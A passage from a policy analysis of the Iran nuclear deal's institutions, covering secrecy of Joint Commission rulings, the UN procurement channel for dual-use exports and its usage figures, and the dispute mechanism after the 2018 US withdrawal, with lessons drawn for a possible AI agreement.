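The case for confidentiality is strongest for commercial information. Companies would have had little reason to use the procurement channel if it exposed their customers and designs to competitors. Clawson, who criticized the commission's secrecy, accepted an exception for commercial secrets.

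### The case against it

Secrecy made ordinary decisions look like favours. Clawson observed that every decision that became public had favoured Iran, which raised the suspicion that the other members would agree to anything. Nobody outside the commission could test that suspicion, because any refusals were secret too. If the commission had turned down Iranian requests, publishing the refusals would have been its best defence.

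Kirby said the administration had briefed Congress "frequently and comprehensively", in classified settings as far as he knew. Confidential briefings did not solve the problem, because members who learned of a ruling this way could question officials about it but could not use it to reassure voters or answer a critic in public.

The commission also kept no public record of its precedents. The institute wrote that Iran was believed to be citing the 19 hot cells as grounds for requesting more. Only the participants knew what they had agreed before and could argue about how far it applied. Other governments and outside experts couldn't tell whether the commission was treating similar requests alike.

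The secrecy did not last. Officials leaked the rulings within eight months, and opponents were the first to describe them. Clawson thought the United States could have prevented this, because under the consensus rule it could refuse to approve decisions unless the commission published them. That threat would have been strongest in early January 2016, when Iran needed the rulings to get sanctions relief. But the Obama administration also wanted the deal to start on time, and any other member could have refused to publish. A member can use the consensus rule to force publication only when the others want the decision more than secrecy.

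### What can stay secret

A ruling that changes what a member may hold, build or do should be public, including its quantities and conditions. The Iran deal's limits were public, so anyone who judged Iran's compliance without seeing the rulings was using the wrong limits. The decisions on waste, hot cells and heavy water were all rulings of this kind, and nothing in the published texts obviously needed protection. The dates and subjects of formal complaints should also be public, if only to avoid disputes like the one over whether Iran had lodged a complaint in 2018.

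The commission can keep its discussions, drafts and negotiating positions secret indefinitely. It can also withhold company names, technical designs and the intelligence behind a refusal, but it should publish how many proposals it refused and for what broad types of goods. It could keep a dispute over access to a suspect site secret until inspectors have visited or the deadline has passed, and then publish the outcome. The inspected state already knows about the request, but earlier publicity could harden its position.

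Drafters could achieve most of this by reversing the default in paragraph 3.4. Rulings would become public after, say, 30 days unless every member agreed to withhold them, with a standing exception for commercial and intelligence information, which would probably be wider in an AI agreement. A single member could insist on publication, whereas under the Iran deal a single member could prevent it. The powder-plant decision shows that members can agree on a ruling and release it almost immediately, though leaks had already left them little to protect.

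Members might respond by putting less in writing and relying on private understandings. To discourage this, the agreement could bar members from using unpublished rulings to defend themselves against complaints. A state seeking permission to exceed a limit would then have its own reason to want that permission published.

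## Reviewing sensitive exports: the procurement channel

Earlier UN resolutions had banned many nuclear-related sales to Iran. Resolution 2231 replaced those bans with restrictions that let a state ask permission for a particular sale. States made these requests through the procurement channel, which opened in January 2016 and was due to close in October 2025.

The channel was meant to make up for a weakness in the inspections. Inspectors could watch the plants Iran had declared, but they would have had trouble finding a secret one or a hidden store of parts for expanding the programme quickly if the deal collapsed. In their critical assessment *Status of the Iran Nuclear Deal’s Procurement Channel* (2016, updated 2017), Albright and Stricker argue that an effective channel would reassure other governments that Iran was not importing equipment for either purpose.

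Many of the items were dual-use goods or technology, with both civilian and weapons uses. The same precision machine tool can make car parts or centrifuge parts. A complete ban would have held back ordinary Iranian industry, while free trade would have helped anyone equipping a secret plant. The channel was among the last things the negotiators settled, because their starting positions were incompatible. Behzad Saberi, who represented Iran in the Procurement Working Group, gave this account at a panel described in *The JCPOA Procurement Channel* (2017) by VCDNP, a research centre in Vienna.

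### What needed approval

The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose member countries coordinate their controls on nuclear exports, keeps two lists. One covers nuclear goods, such as reactor equipment and fuel, and the other covers dual-use items. The Iran deal's negotiators adopted both. Under Annex IV, which the EEAS published, a state needed approval for:

- anything on the nuclear list;
- anything on the dual-use list, whether for Iran's permitted nuclear programme or for civilian industry;
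- any other item that the exporting state thought could contribute to activities the deal did not allow;
- services connected with these goods, such as training, finance and brokering;
- Iranian investment in uranium mining and certain other nuclear businesses abroad.

The rule on unlisted items depended on the exporting state's judgement. If its officials saw no danger in a sale, they did not have to propose it for review, and the other governments might never hear of it.

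Some nuclear projects needed only a notification. States had to tell the Security Council and the commission ten days before supplying goods for converting part of the Fordow plant to make stable isotopes, rebuilding the Arak reactor, or exchanging Iran's surplus enriched uranium for natural uranium. For light-water reactors, such as the one at Bushehr, the exporting state had to notify the Council within ten days of the transfer.

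Albright and Stricker object strongly to the exemptions for Fordow and Arak. They write that Russia pushed for them with China's help, and that these were the two countries doing the work at the sites. In their view, sensitive centrifuge technology could be transferred at Fordow without the other governments being able to stop it. But the deal required both sites to be converted, and if every shipment had needed approval, a single government could have delayed work that Iran had promised to do. The negotiators could have reduced the risk by requiring one approval for each project, with a list of permitted equipment, and a new proposal for anything else.

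### From the exporting company to the Security Council

Exporters had to apply through their own governments, which decided whether to submit a proposal. According to the JCPOA Joint Commission's *Information on the Procurement Channel* (2017), the proposal had to describe the item, identify the exporter and the importer, and state what the item was for and where the buyer would use it. It also needed a certificate from the Iranian authorities confirming the stated use. Iran's atomic energy organisation signed certificates for nuclear uses, and its Ministry of Industry, Mine and Trade signed those for civilian uses. The exporting state could provide the export licence number, contract date and transport details later, but had to do so before shipment.

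The proposal then went through these steps:

1. The exporting state sent it to the UN Security Council. UN staff translated it into English if necessary, usually within two days, and passed it to the Coordinator.
2. Within one working day, the Coordinator sent it to the seven states in the Procurement Working Group, and also to the IAEA if the item was for nuclear use. The clock started at this point.
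3. Each of the seven had 20 working days to approve the proposal, reject it or ask for more time. A request for more time normally gave everyone another ten working days.
4. The group recommended approval as soon as all seven had agreed, or after 30 working days if nobody had objected.
5. If any state objected, two members of the group could refer the proposal to the full commission within five working days. The commission then had ten working days to decide by consensus.
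6. The Coordinator sent the recommendation to the Security Council within 35 working days of the start, or 45 if the case had gone to the full commission.
7. The recommendation took effect after another five working days unless the Council adopted a resolution rejecting it.

Step 4 contains a no-objection rule, under which a proposal passes unless someone objects before a deadline. This rule prevented a government from blocking trade by failing to reply. But silence counted as approval only after the full 30 working days, so an exporter who wanted an earlier answer needed all seven states to respond.

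Under the working rules that the JCPOA Joint Commission adopted in January 2016, a rejection by one state within the first 20 working days ended the Procurement Working Group's review, even if another state had asked for more time. Referral to the full commission gave the other states a chance to persuade the objecting state, but they could not outvote it because the commission also needed consensus.

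Iran was one of the seven reviewers, so it could see who had approved or rejected each sale. It had little need for its power to object, since no proposal was complete without an Iranian certificate. Annex IV also did not bar members of the group from helping to decide on their own export proposals.

The last step made it difficult for the Security Council to overturn a recommendation. Under the *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2016), any Council member could call for a vote to reject one, but a resolution needs nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members. Albright and Stricker expected the United States to be able to block an unwelcome sale in the Council, but it could not have done so alone, and Russia or China could have vetoed the attempt.

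Until May 2018 this hardly mattered, because the United States could block any sale in the Procurement Working Group. When it left the deal, it gave up that veto and kept only its much weaker power in the Security Council. A government considering withdrawal from a similar body would have to weigh losing its say over what the others sell.

### An example: a German machine tool

Suppose that in September 2017 a German company wants to sell a machine tool to an Iranian car-parts factory. Germany's export control office requires a certificate from the Iranian industry ministry before it processes the application. The table shows what happens to the proposal if it is approved and if it is refused, counting only weekends as days off.

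| Step | Approval | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Germany submits the proposal | 8 September | 8 September |
| The Coordinator circulates it | 11 September | 11 September |
| First deadline, after 20 working days | 9 October: six states approve and one asks for more time | 9 October: six states approve and one rejects |
| Next deadline | 23 October: the last state has not replied, which counts as approval | 16 October: Germany and Iran refer the case to the full commission |
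| Full commission | Not involved | 30 October: no consensus |
| The Council receives the recommendation | 24 October | 31 October |
| The recommendation takes effect | End of 31 October | End of 7 November |

In the first case, the Council sends Germany a letter of approval after 53 days. The exporter can show this letter to customs. The approval may also cover payment, shipping and insurance directly related to the sale, if Germany supplies the details in advance.

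In the second case, Germany can answer the objections it has been told about and resubmit the proposal under its original UN reference number. It may also have to resubmit if the quantity, the buyer or the factory's address changes, even if nobody has objected.

Actual reviews took about as long as the example suggests. A UN official told the VCDNP panel that reviews up to June 2017 had taken between 42 and 58 calendar days, with an average of 47. If all seven states had approved the German tool on the last day of the first deadline, its review would have taken 39 days. The fastest actual review took slightly longer, so at least one government probably used all or most of its time on each proposal.

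### Time to investigate

Exporters had to go through the review in addition to national licensing. Officials at an event described in VCDNP's *JCPOA Procurement Channel* (2018) said the review added about 50 days on average and called the process straightforward.

Each agency within a government typically had one to five days to review a proposal, according to officials who spoke to Albright and Stricker. In that time it might have to find out who owned the Iranian buyer and whether the buyer had links to the military. Albright and Stricker recommended adding several weeks to the review. Until then, they argued, the United States and the European members should reject any proposal they had not had time to investigate.

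The existing rules allowed this, since a state could object without proving anything and the exporter could try again. But if states had often objected this way, rejection would have replaced approval as the default under the no-objection rule, and exporters might have stopped using the channel. It would be better to let a reviewer pause the deadline once by asking the exporter a specific question.

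The members also disagreed about what evidence to use. Countries in the Nuclear Suppliers Group tell one another when they refuse to sell to an Iranian buyer, so that the buyer cannot go to another country instead. Albright and Stricker write that Russia proposed deleting these records. Albright and Stricker wanted the application form to state whether another country had already turned down the buyer. That would have saved reviewers time, and the exporting state could have checked for refusals before applying.

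### Checking where the goods went

After delivery, Iran had to allow end-use verification, a check that the item was where the buyer had declared and was being used as declared. The list the item was on determined who carried out the check.

Iran had to give the IAEA access to the places where items on the nuclear list were to be used. The agency already had inspectors in the country and could compare what they saw with its other information about the programme.

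For dual-use items, Resolution 2231 required the exporting state to have obtained the right to check how the items were used, and to be able to exercise that right effectively. That state and Iran were to agree on the details. The commission would provide experts if the exporting state asked for them, or if the members thought it necessary when they approved the sale.

The exporting state had to be able to visit, but neither Annex IV nor the working rules required it to do so or to report the result. Albright and Stricker knew of no reported end-use check by mid-2017. Some checks may have taken place without publicity, but the other members had no guarantee that any would happen. The exporting state also had a commercial interest in the sale and would have had to send staff to Iran. A government more suspicious of the buyer had no right to make the visit itself.

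Albright and Stricker proposed that any member of the Procurement Working Group should be able to check dual-use items, and should report its findings to the Security Council and the IAEA. Iran might have feared that rival governments would use such visits to gather intelligence on its industry. As a compromise, a joint team could check a fixed share of deliveries, chosen at random, with the exporting state taking part. The members could at least have required a report on earlier deliveries before allowing further sales to the same buyer.

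### Fifty-two proposals

States submitted far fewer proposals than many officials had expected. The total was 37 by mid-2018 (UN Security Council, *Letter dated 21 June 2018 from the Security Council Facilitator*, 2018), 42 by that December (UN Security Council, *Letter dated 11 December 2018 from the Security Council Facilitator*, 2018), and 52 by December 2024 (UN Security Council, *Letter dated 16 December 2024 from the Security Council Facilitator*, 2024).

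| Date | Submitted | Approved | Rejected | Withdrawn | Under review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | 37 | 24 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| December 2018 | 42 | 28 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| December 2024 | 52 | 37 | 5 | 10 | 0 |

No state submitted another proposal in the following six months, according to the United Nations' *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2025), so the December 2024 figures are probably final. The channel had closed by 18 October 2025, whether one believes that UN sanctions returned that September or that Resolution 2231 expired in October.

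The Council approved 71% of all proposals, or 88% of those that the exporting state did not withdraw. The process took 50 calendar days on average. The public figures do not include reasons for the withdrawals. Some exporters may have expected a refusal, while others may have lost the contract.

Five states submitted all 52 proposals. The Council's facilitator did not name them but said they came from three of the UN's regional groups and included states outside the deal. About two thirds of the first 16 proposals came from Germany, according to Albright and Stricker. Some of these appear to have been for equipment that Germany had refused to let its companies sell before the deal.

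Most of those 16 proposals concerned ordinary industry. Six were for Iranian car makers, two for the oil and gas industry, and three for displays or demonstrations. The others included one each for an aluminium can maker, a pharmaceutical company and the dental industry. The goods included machine tools, carbon fibre, capacitors and a pump. The Council approved the only proposal for the nuclear industry, in which Russia wanted to pay for Iranian heavy water with uranium ore concentrate.

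Use of the channel grew at first, then fell. States submitted six proposals in 2016 and 18 in 2017, counting by the UN's reporting periods, which end in December. They submitted 13 in the half-year to June 2018 but only five in the next half-year, as the Washington Institute's *In the Scramble to Save the Iran Deal, Don’t Forget Procurement* noted. They submitted ten over the following six years. The UN Security Council's *Letter dated 4 December 2019 from the Security Council Facilitator* (2019) recorded none in the second half of 2019, and its *Letter dated 3 December 2020 from the Security Council Facilitator* (2020) recorded three a year later, all from one state.

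The Procurement Working Group kept meeting anyway. It had met 49 times by December 2019 and 99 times by May 2025, when it had nothing under review, according to the commission's report in the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 28 May 2025 from the President of the Security Council* (2025). That is almost two meetings for every proposal. The group continued even though the full commission did not meet at all in the second half of 2024. Regular meetings kept the procedure ready for use and gave officials from the remaining six states a reason to talk, but they could not make companies willing to sell to Iran.

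Even in its busiest half-year, the group received only about one proposal every two weeks, so nobody knows whether seven governments could meet the same deadlines for goods that sell in large volumes, such as AI chips.

### Why states made so little use of the channel

At the 2017 panel, Saberi said that governments, companies and banks needed time to learn about the channel, and that Iran had needed time to decide who would sign its end-use certificates. Commercial contracts also take time to negotiate. The early figures fit this explanation, since the number of proposals rose as the procedure became more familiar. But unfamiliarity cannot explain the fall in mid-2018, because exporters already knew how to use the channel by then.

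Lack of finance probably constrained the channel throughout. The Washington Institute's *Iran's Procurement Channel (Part 1)* points out that international banks were reluctant to deal with Iran, and even more reluctant to handle payments for dual-use goods. The Council could approve the payment along with the sale, but it could not make a bank handle the money. This helps explain why the channel was little used even while sanctions were lifted. The public record does not show how many sales failed for this reason, since those cases would never have reached the UN.

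American sanctions are the best explanation for the decline. President Trump announced their return in May 2018, and they came back into force in August and November. They affected, among others, the Iranian car and energy industries, which were the declared buyers in half of the first 16 proposals. A European company that obtained UN approval could still face American penalties for the same sale. The drop also began about a year before Iran exceeded the deal's limits, so Iran's breaches don't explain why it started.

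In December 2018 the Washington Institute thought it was too early to be sure that sanctions had reduced use of the channel, because the numbers were so small. Use was very low in the years that followed, which strengthens the case, but other events, such as Iran's own breaches and the pandemic, may also have contributed.

Saberi also suggested that demand in Iran was lower than expected because manufacturers, after years of sanctions, had learned to make some equipment themselves or do without it, and would not redesign their factories around imports that might soon stop again. This is plausible, and the American withdrawal showed that their caution was justified. But Saberi was defending a government accused of buying goods elsewhere, for which low demand was a convenient explanation.

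A less innocent reason, according to the Washington Institute, is that some Iranian buyers kept using the unofficial suppliers they had relied on under sanctions. This made foreign banks and companies more wary of Iran, which gave those buyers less reason to change. Purchases outside the channel could account for some of the missing proposals, but the known cases are too few to show how many.

### Purchases outside the channel

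By the end of 2016, the UN Secretary-General had received no reports of nuclear-related sales to Iran that broke the resolution (United Nations, 2016). He relied on governments to report such sales. In April 2018 the United Arab Emirates told the UN that between May 2016 and December 2017 it had seized four shipments of suspected dual-use items on their way to Iran. The shipments contained metal parts, capacitors and a laboratory instrument. The United States soon alleged that Iran had obtained aluminium alloys and carbon fibre without approval.

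UN officials asked the countries where the goods had been made whether they met the technical criteria for review. By December 2018 the answers were mixed:

- The tungsten parts and the capacitors did not meet the criteria, so nobody had needed permission to sell them.
- The instrument did meet them, according to its country of manufacture, which had not finished its own review.
- There was no further information on a titanium rod.
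- The UN had reached no conclusion on the aluminium and carbon fibre.

These results show how hard it was to settle even a specific allegation, though they do not prove a large secret trade. The UN relied on the country of manufacture to classify its own product, and the Washington Institute notes that no outside body checked the classification. A government that had failed to control an export could avoid embarrassment by saying the item fell just below the threshold.

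The Procurement Working Group reviewed the proposals that states chose to submit and did not investigate. The IAEA could look for undeclared nuclear work in Iran, but a machine tool in an ordinary factory was not necessarily its concern. Western intelligence agencies might know more, but they could be reluctant to share it, as with information about suspect sites.

Iran maintained that the exporting state was responsible for seeking approval, and repeated this in a June 2018 letter to the UN. The Washington Institute reports that Iran had insisted on this during the negotiations. The rule made some sense, since governments license their own exporters. But it meant that an Iranian buyer could receive goods that should have gone through the channel but had not, and the supplier's government would have to explain why.

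Iran still had some responsibility under the deal, because it and all the other participants promised in Annex IV to take part in these transfers only after approval. Any participant could take a suspicious purchase to the dispute mechanism. The other participants therefore had grounds for a complaint against Iran if they could show that its government was involved.

Even then, they lacked a suitable penalty. Few governments would want to bring back all UN sanctions over one unapproved shipment, but Albright and Stricker point out that the deal offered no milder penalty. It did not require Iran to return goods it should not have received. They suggested smaller penalties, such as slowing or suspending approvals, which would have had the most effect while the channel was busy and little effect after 2018.

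An agreement that controls exports could avoid some of these problems by having the seller's government report each shipment that leaves and the buyer's government report each one that arrives. Mismatches would then show up without any intelligence work. The agreement would also need a technical office that could examine seized goods and decide whether they were on the list. Neither measure would catch a sale that both governments wanted to hide.

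### The case for the channel

The channel's defenders valued it for the transparency it provided, not for the number of proposals. The commission's members described it in their reports as a "transparency and confidence-building instrument". Participants at the 2017 VCDNP event similarly argued that it gave every party another way to see that the others were keeping their commitments.

The channel was valuable partly because seven governments learned from each proposal what an Iranian company was buying, from whom, and where it planned to use the item. If the item later turned up somewhere else, they could compare what they found with a signed Iranian certificate. Even Albright and Stricker called the channel potentially valuable and wanted to extend it indefinitely.

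The channel also made a sale without approval a violation in itself. Customs officers only had to find that an item was on the list and that the Council had not approved the sale, without proving that the item was for a weapon. The Emirati seizures show that governments were checking shipments, although two of the seized items turned out not to be covered.

The clearest example of deterrence is a sale of 950 tonnes of natural uranium to Iran that Kazakhstan considered but never submitted to the UN. According to Albright and Stricker's sources, the six states that had negotiated with Iran advised Kazakhstan not to submit a proposal because they would not approve it. The Procurement Working Group did not formally give preliminary decisions, but governments could evidently do so in private. The five recorded refusals therefore understate the channel's effect on exports. It is not known how many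 other sellers decided not to seek approval, and some of them may have sold their goods anyway.

States continued to report on the exempt projects after the proposals had stopped. In the year to June 2025, they sent the Council 12 notifications of nuclear-related transfers and activities that did not need approval. The other governments could read about these but had no power to stop them.

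## Handling a complaint, and what happened when the United States left

A participant that found an unapproved export, or any other breach, could take it to the dispute mechanism, a staged complaints procedure in paragraphs 36 and 37 of the deal. American and European negotiators designed it mainly to deal with Iranian cheating. Its first major test came in May 2018, when the United States left the deal while inspectors were reporting that Iran was keeping its commitments.

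### Thirty-five days

*UNSC Res 2231* (2016) includes the text of both paragraphs. A complaint started in the Joint Commission and could take up to 35 days, or longer if the members agreed to extend the time limits. The table shows how those limits would have applied to the E3's complaint of 14 January 2020 if nobody had extended them.

| Stage | Time allowed | Last day for the E3's complaint |
|---|---|---|
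| The Joint Commission tries to resolve the issue | 15 days | 29 January 2020 |
| Foreign ministers review it, an Advisory Board gives an opinion, or both happen at once | 15 days | 13 February 2020 |
| The commission considers the board's opinion | 5 days | 18 February 2020 |

A complainant that was still dissatisfied could then stop carrying out some or all of its own commitments, notify the Security Council, or do both. If it notified the Council, UN sanctions would return unless the Council voted within 30 days to keep them lifted. On this timetable the E3 could have gone to the Council in February 2020. They went on 28 August 2025, 2,053 days after they had complained.

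The complainant could use either remedy only if it considered the problem "significant non-performance". The negotiators did not define this term and left the judgement to the complainant. A state that went to the Security Council also had to describe its good-faith efforts to exhaust the procedure.

The commission and the ministers could extend their own stages by consensus, with no limit on how often or for how long. The complainant had to agree to any extension, so the accused state could not use extensions by itself to stall. The negotiators did not say how an open-ended extension would end, which became a problem after 2020.

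Either side could ask for the three-member Advisory Board. According to Mallard and Sabet, the negotiators did not discuss the board in depth and assumed that the two sides would agree on its independent third member. In *The JCPOA Dispute Mechanism*, an analysis for Iran Watch, Curtis and Lincy (2020) point out that the deal contains no process for choosing that member. Nobody had the power to fill a seat if the two sides disagreed or one of them refused to take part.

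The board's opinion was non-binding, but the Security Council was to take it into account, so a state with a strong case might still have wanted one. There is no public record of a board ever meeting.

### Who could complain about whom

The other participants could complain only about Iran. For example, if American sanctions prevented French companies from doing business that the deal was supposed to allow, Iran could use the mechanism against the United States, but France could not.

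The deal's remedies were poorly suited to Iran. If it took a complaint about American sanctions to the Security Council, the most likely result was the return of UN sanctions on Iran. Its only other remedy was to cut back its own commitments, which would also hurt participants that had done nothing wrong.

Iran had two other provisions to rely on. Under paragraph 24, it could raise a sanction that was blocking the promised relief, first with the government responsible and then with the commission. The talks with that government had no deadline. Mallard and Sabet note that the deal does not make clear whether Iran could then reduce its compliance on its own or needed authorisation.

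Paragraph 26 was more useful to Iran. It records Iran's statement that it would treat the return of American or EU sanctions as grounds to stop performing its commitments "in whole or in part", and it does not require Iran to file a complaint or wait before stopping. But the other participants only recorded this statement and did not expressly agree that Iran would be entitled to stop.

### The American withdrawal

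President Trump ended American participation on 8 May 2018 and ordered officials to restore the sanctions within 180 days. According to the International Court of Justice's *Alleged Violations of the 1955 Treaty of Amity* (2021), he cited the military activities of Iran and Iranian-backed forces in the region, Iran's support for terrorism, and its public refusal to let inspectors into military sites. He also noted that Iran had twice exceeded the deal's heavy-water limit in 2016.

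Those excesses were the only measured breaches of the deal's limits. In its next report, on 24 May, the IAEA again confirmed that Iran was keeping its nuclear commitments.

Mallard and Sabet note that the United States never used the dispute mechanism while it was a member. The mechanism could not have stopped it from restoring UN sanctions, because a complainant could judge for itself whether a breach was significant. But to use the mechanism, the administration would have had to name a breach and spend up to 35 days hearing Iran's answer, and the other members would probably have taken Iran's side. Leaving was quicker, because the deal had no notice period and did not require a departing state to settle complaints first.

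By its own account to the UN, Iran had already sent the Coordinator 12 official letters complaining of American non-performance (Iran Watch, *Letter from the Permanent Representative of Iran to the United Nations*). In December 2016 it called the extension of the Iran Sanctions Act a "significant breach". In March 2017 it accused the new administration of "total and open hostility", according to a letter that the United Nations (2018) circulated.

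These complaints led to at least one meeting and an American assurance, but no known finding that the United States had broken the deal. The United States could have blocked such a finding under the consensus rule.

### Eleven objectives

The remaining members wanted Iran to stay within the deal's limits, so they tried to preserve its trade after the United States left. Much of the threat to that trade came from American secondary sanctions, which penalise foreign companies for doing business with Iran. A European bank that handled an Iranian payment could lose access to the American market.

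On 16 May 2018 the European Commission began updating the EU's blocking statute, a law that forbids European companies to comply with such sanctions. Davenport's *Joint Commission Discusses U.S. Withdrawal* reports that the Commission also took steps to let the European Investment Bank consider financing projects in Iran, and encouraged governments to explore paying for oil through direct transfers to Iran's central bank. The political directors met as the Joint Commission on 25 May.

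Ministers met on 6 July at Iran's request. In EEAS's *Statement from the Joint Commission of the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2018), they affirmed their commitment to eleven objectives:

- wider economic relations with Iran;
- working payment channels;
- continued exports of Iranian oil, gas condensate and petrochemicals;
- sea, land, air and rail links;
- export credit;
- support for companies trading with Iran, especially small ones;
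- more investment in Iran;
- protection for companies' investments and other business there;
- meetings between public and private experts, including through business councils;
- practical help with trade and investment;
- protection for companies from American sanctions.

The ministers set no amounts or deadlines and made no particular government responsible for any objective. Several objectives also overlap. But the ministers called the economic benefits of lifting sanctions an "essential part" of the deal, and Iran could cite that statement when the benefits failed to appear.

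The ministers said they "deeply regret" the American withdrawal. In *Russian Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov's Remarks to the Media*, Lavrov (2018) said that everyone at the meeting had agreed the withdrawal was a major violation. If so, the members chose not to include that view in their joint statement. A formal finding might have helped Iran's case, but it would not have changed American policy.

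The updated blocking statute and the investment bank's new mandate took effect on 7 August, according to the EEAS's *Implementation of the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. The EEAS reported that in June 2019 the commission was still arranging expert talks on "practical solutions" to the problems ministers had listed a year earlier.

### INSTEX

The best-known attempt at a payment channel was INSTEX, the Instrument in Support of Trade Exchanges. The E3 set it up in January 2019 as a company in France, and six more European countries later joined.

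INSTEX was meant to reduce the need for payments between Europe and Iran. Suppose a German company sells medicine to an Iranian hospital, while a French company buys pistachios from an Iranian farm. The French buyer pays the German seller, and the Iranian hospital pays the Iranian farm through a partner company in Iran. Both sellers receive their money without a bank sending any across the border. The arrangement works only if enough trade flows in both directions.

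Hardly anyone had used INSTEX by February 2020, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Dispute Resolution Mechanism that Could Lead to the Snap Back*, an article on a blog for arbitration lawyers. Companies feared American penalties more than European enforcement of the blocking statute. INSTEX also had no banking licence and, according to the blog, did little more than match European traders with Iranian ones. In the 2025 letter that the IAEA published, Iran's foreign minister, Araghchi, called INSTEX "inadequate and symbolic" and wrote that it never handled a meaningful volume of trade.

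The Wolters Kluwer article argues that Europe did not break the deal, because the EU had ended its own nuclear-related economic sanctions and had never promised to make up for American ones. Araghchi argues that Europe did break it, because it failed to normalise trade and did not meaningfully fulfil any of the eleven commitments.

In 2018 and 2019, the Europeans had the stronger case on the text. They had lifted their sanctions as promised, and the deal committed the participants only to "agree on steps" to ensure Iran's access to trade, technology, finance and energy. But Iran had accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for an economic recovery, not for changes to European regulations. Private banks and companies stayed away, as they had from the procurement channel, so negotiators of an AI agreement would do better to promise benefits that governments can deliver themselves.

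### Iran goes to court

Ten days after the July meeting, Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states. It based the case on the Treaty of Amity, a 1955 agreement on commerce and consular rights that both countries still recognised as in force. Iran asked for an end to the restored sanctions and for compensation.

On 3 October 2018, 79 days after Iran filed the case, the court provisionally ordered the United States to remove obstacles that the sanctions created for exports to Iran of medicine, medical devices, food, farm goods, and the parts and services needed for aircraft safety. The United States also had to allow the related payments. The same day, it gave the one year's notice required to end the treaty.

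In February 2019 Iran asked the court to make the United States explain how it was complying. Both governments sent information, and the court left the question for a later stage of the case.

The United States argued that the case was really about the nuclear deal, which it described as a political arrangement with no legally binding obligations and no role for the court. The court rejected this objection in February 2021, reasoning that the same act could fall under more than one agreement, and that a dispute could still be about the Treaty of Amity even if it arose from the American withdrawal from the deal. The United States also argued that most of the sanctions concerned Iran's trade with other countries and so fell outside the treaty. The court left this question for a full hearing and did not yet decide whether the sanctions were lawful.

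The court thus gave Iran a binding order against the United States, which the commission had not done. But the order covered only a small part of the sanctions, and Iran could sue only because an unrelated 1955 treaty gave the court jurisdiction. The treaty's notice period also mattered, because it prevented a government from withdrawing immediately. A new agreement could likewise keep a departing member bound for a year and let complaints filed in that time continue.

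### Iran's five steps

Iran kept to the limits for a year after the American withdrawal, then reduced its compliance in five steps.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 2019 | Iran announces that it will stop carrying out some of its commitments |
| July 2019 | It exceeds the 300 kg cap and the 3.67% enrichment limit |
| September 2019 | It expands work on advanced centrifuges |
| November 2019 | It restarts uranium enrichment at Fordow |
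| January 2020 | It announces that it will no longer observe any limit on the number of centrifuges |

Mallard and Sabet think Iran wanted leverage for future talks with the United States and wanted to show its frustration with the other members. The gradual approach helped because each step gave the Europeans a reason to object, while Iran's promise to reverse its measures if it received the benefits of the deal gave them a reason to keep negotiating.

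The commission discussed the reductions well before anyone filed a formal complaint about them. Both the E3 and Iran asked for an extraordinary meeting in July 2019, according to Iran Watch's *Chair's Statement Following the 28 July 2019 Meeting of the Joint Commission* (2019). Crisis Group reported that at a later meeting the other members expressed "serious concerns" and urged Iran to return to full implementation, but Iran went on to take its fifth step.

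Iran called its reductions a remedy for other participants' breaches, while the E3 called the reductions themselves breaches. Curtis and Lincy conclude that the deal's text appears to favour the E3, because a participant had to try the formal procedure before it stopped meeting its commitments. The Wolters Kluwer article agrees and criticises Iran for choosing its own remedy outside the agreed process.

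Paragraph 26 weakens this argument. In it, Iran said that restored sanctions would free it from its commitments, and it did not say that it would complain first. The United States then restored sanctions. The E3 could reply that a statement by one side does not override a procedure that everyone accepted. The negotiators probably left the contradiction because resolving it would have reopened the question of what Iran could do if sanctions returned.

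### Two histories of the same mechanism

Iran had a stronger claim that its reductions were a permitted remedy if it had already used the mechanism, so the two sides argued about dates.

| Date | Iran's account | The E3's account |
|---|---|---|
| 10 May 2018 | Iran activates the mechanism in a letter to the Coordinator | Iran makes no formal complaint |
| 25 May and 6 July 2018 | Political directors, then ministers, consider Iran's complaint | The meetings are not part of the mechanism |
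| From May 2019 | Iran applies its remedy | Iran breaks its commitments |
| 14 January 2020 | The E3 wrongly complain about a legitimate remedy | The E3 activate the mechanism for the first time |
| 3 July 2020 | Iran complains again, this time about the E3 | Iran activates the mechanism for the first time |

Iran's Mission to the UN wrote in August 2025 that "sequence matters." The Coordinator's list of formal uses of the mechanism matched the E3's account. By contrast, Mallard and Sabet report that Mohammad Javad Zarif, Iran's former foreign minister, claimed in July 2020 that Iran had triggered it six times.

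Some evidence supports Iran's position. Araghchi quotes a letter of 21 August 2018 in which Iran stated that it had "invoked the dispute resolution mechanism under paragraph 36". If the quotation is accurate, Iran already held this position almost 17 months before the E3 complained. The political directors also met exactly 15 days after Iran's first letter, and ministers met after them, following the order set out in paragraph 36.

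Other evidence supports the E3. Tasnim News Agency's *Iran's FM Sends Letters to UN Chief, EU's Mogherini on JCPOA* reports that Zarif told reporters in May 2018 that the first letter called for a meeting of the commission. He said such meetings normally began with political directors and moved to ministers if necessary, so the order of the meetings proves little. The ministers also did not mention paragraph 36 in their July statement. The E3 add that the Coordinator's acknowledgement of their own complaint in January 2020 was the first of its kind.

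But paragraph 36 only required a participant to "refer the issue to the Joint Commission", with no particular wording or acknowledgement needed. Iran told the UN on 10 May 2018 that it had asked for specific measures through the commission, which appears to be a referral. Iran's claim to have complained in 2018 is therefore stronger than the E3 conceded.

It is less clear whom the complaint was against. Araghchi later wrote that Iran had acted because the United States withdrew and the Europeans failed to repair the damage. But on 10 May the withdrawal was only two days old, and the Europeans had had little time to repair anything. The complaint must have been mainly about the United States, which had already left the deal and so was not there to answer it.

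Iran also wrote in 2020 that it had initially held back from using its remedy, according to The Iran Primer's *Pompeo, Zarif on Two Years After JCPOA Pullout*. This restraint was generous, but it made the record less clear. A year passed between the complaint and the first reduction, during which nobody formally declared that the procedure had ended. A standard one-page complaint form, naming the accused state and the commitment at issue, and a public notice at the end of each stage would each have prevented much of this argument.

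### Complaints without an end date

The E3 complained on 14 January 2020, nine days after Iran's fifth step. They said they did not want to join the American campaign of "maximum pressure" and still hoped to save the deal. Russia and China criticised them for escalating the dispute. Russia described Iran's reductions as a response to the American withdrawal.

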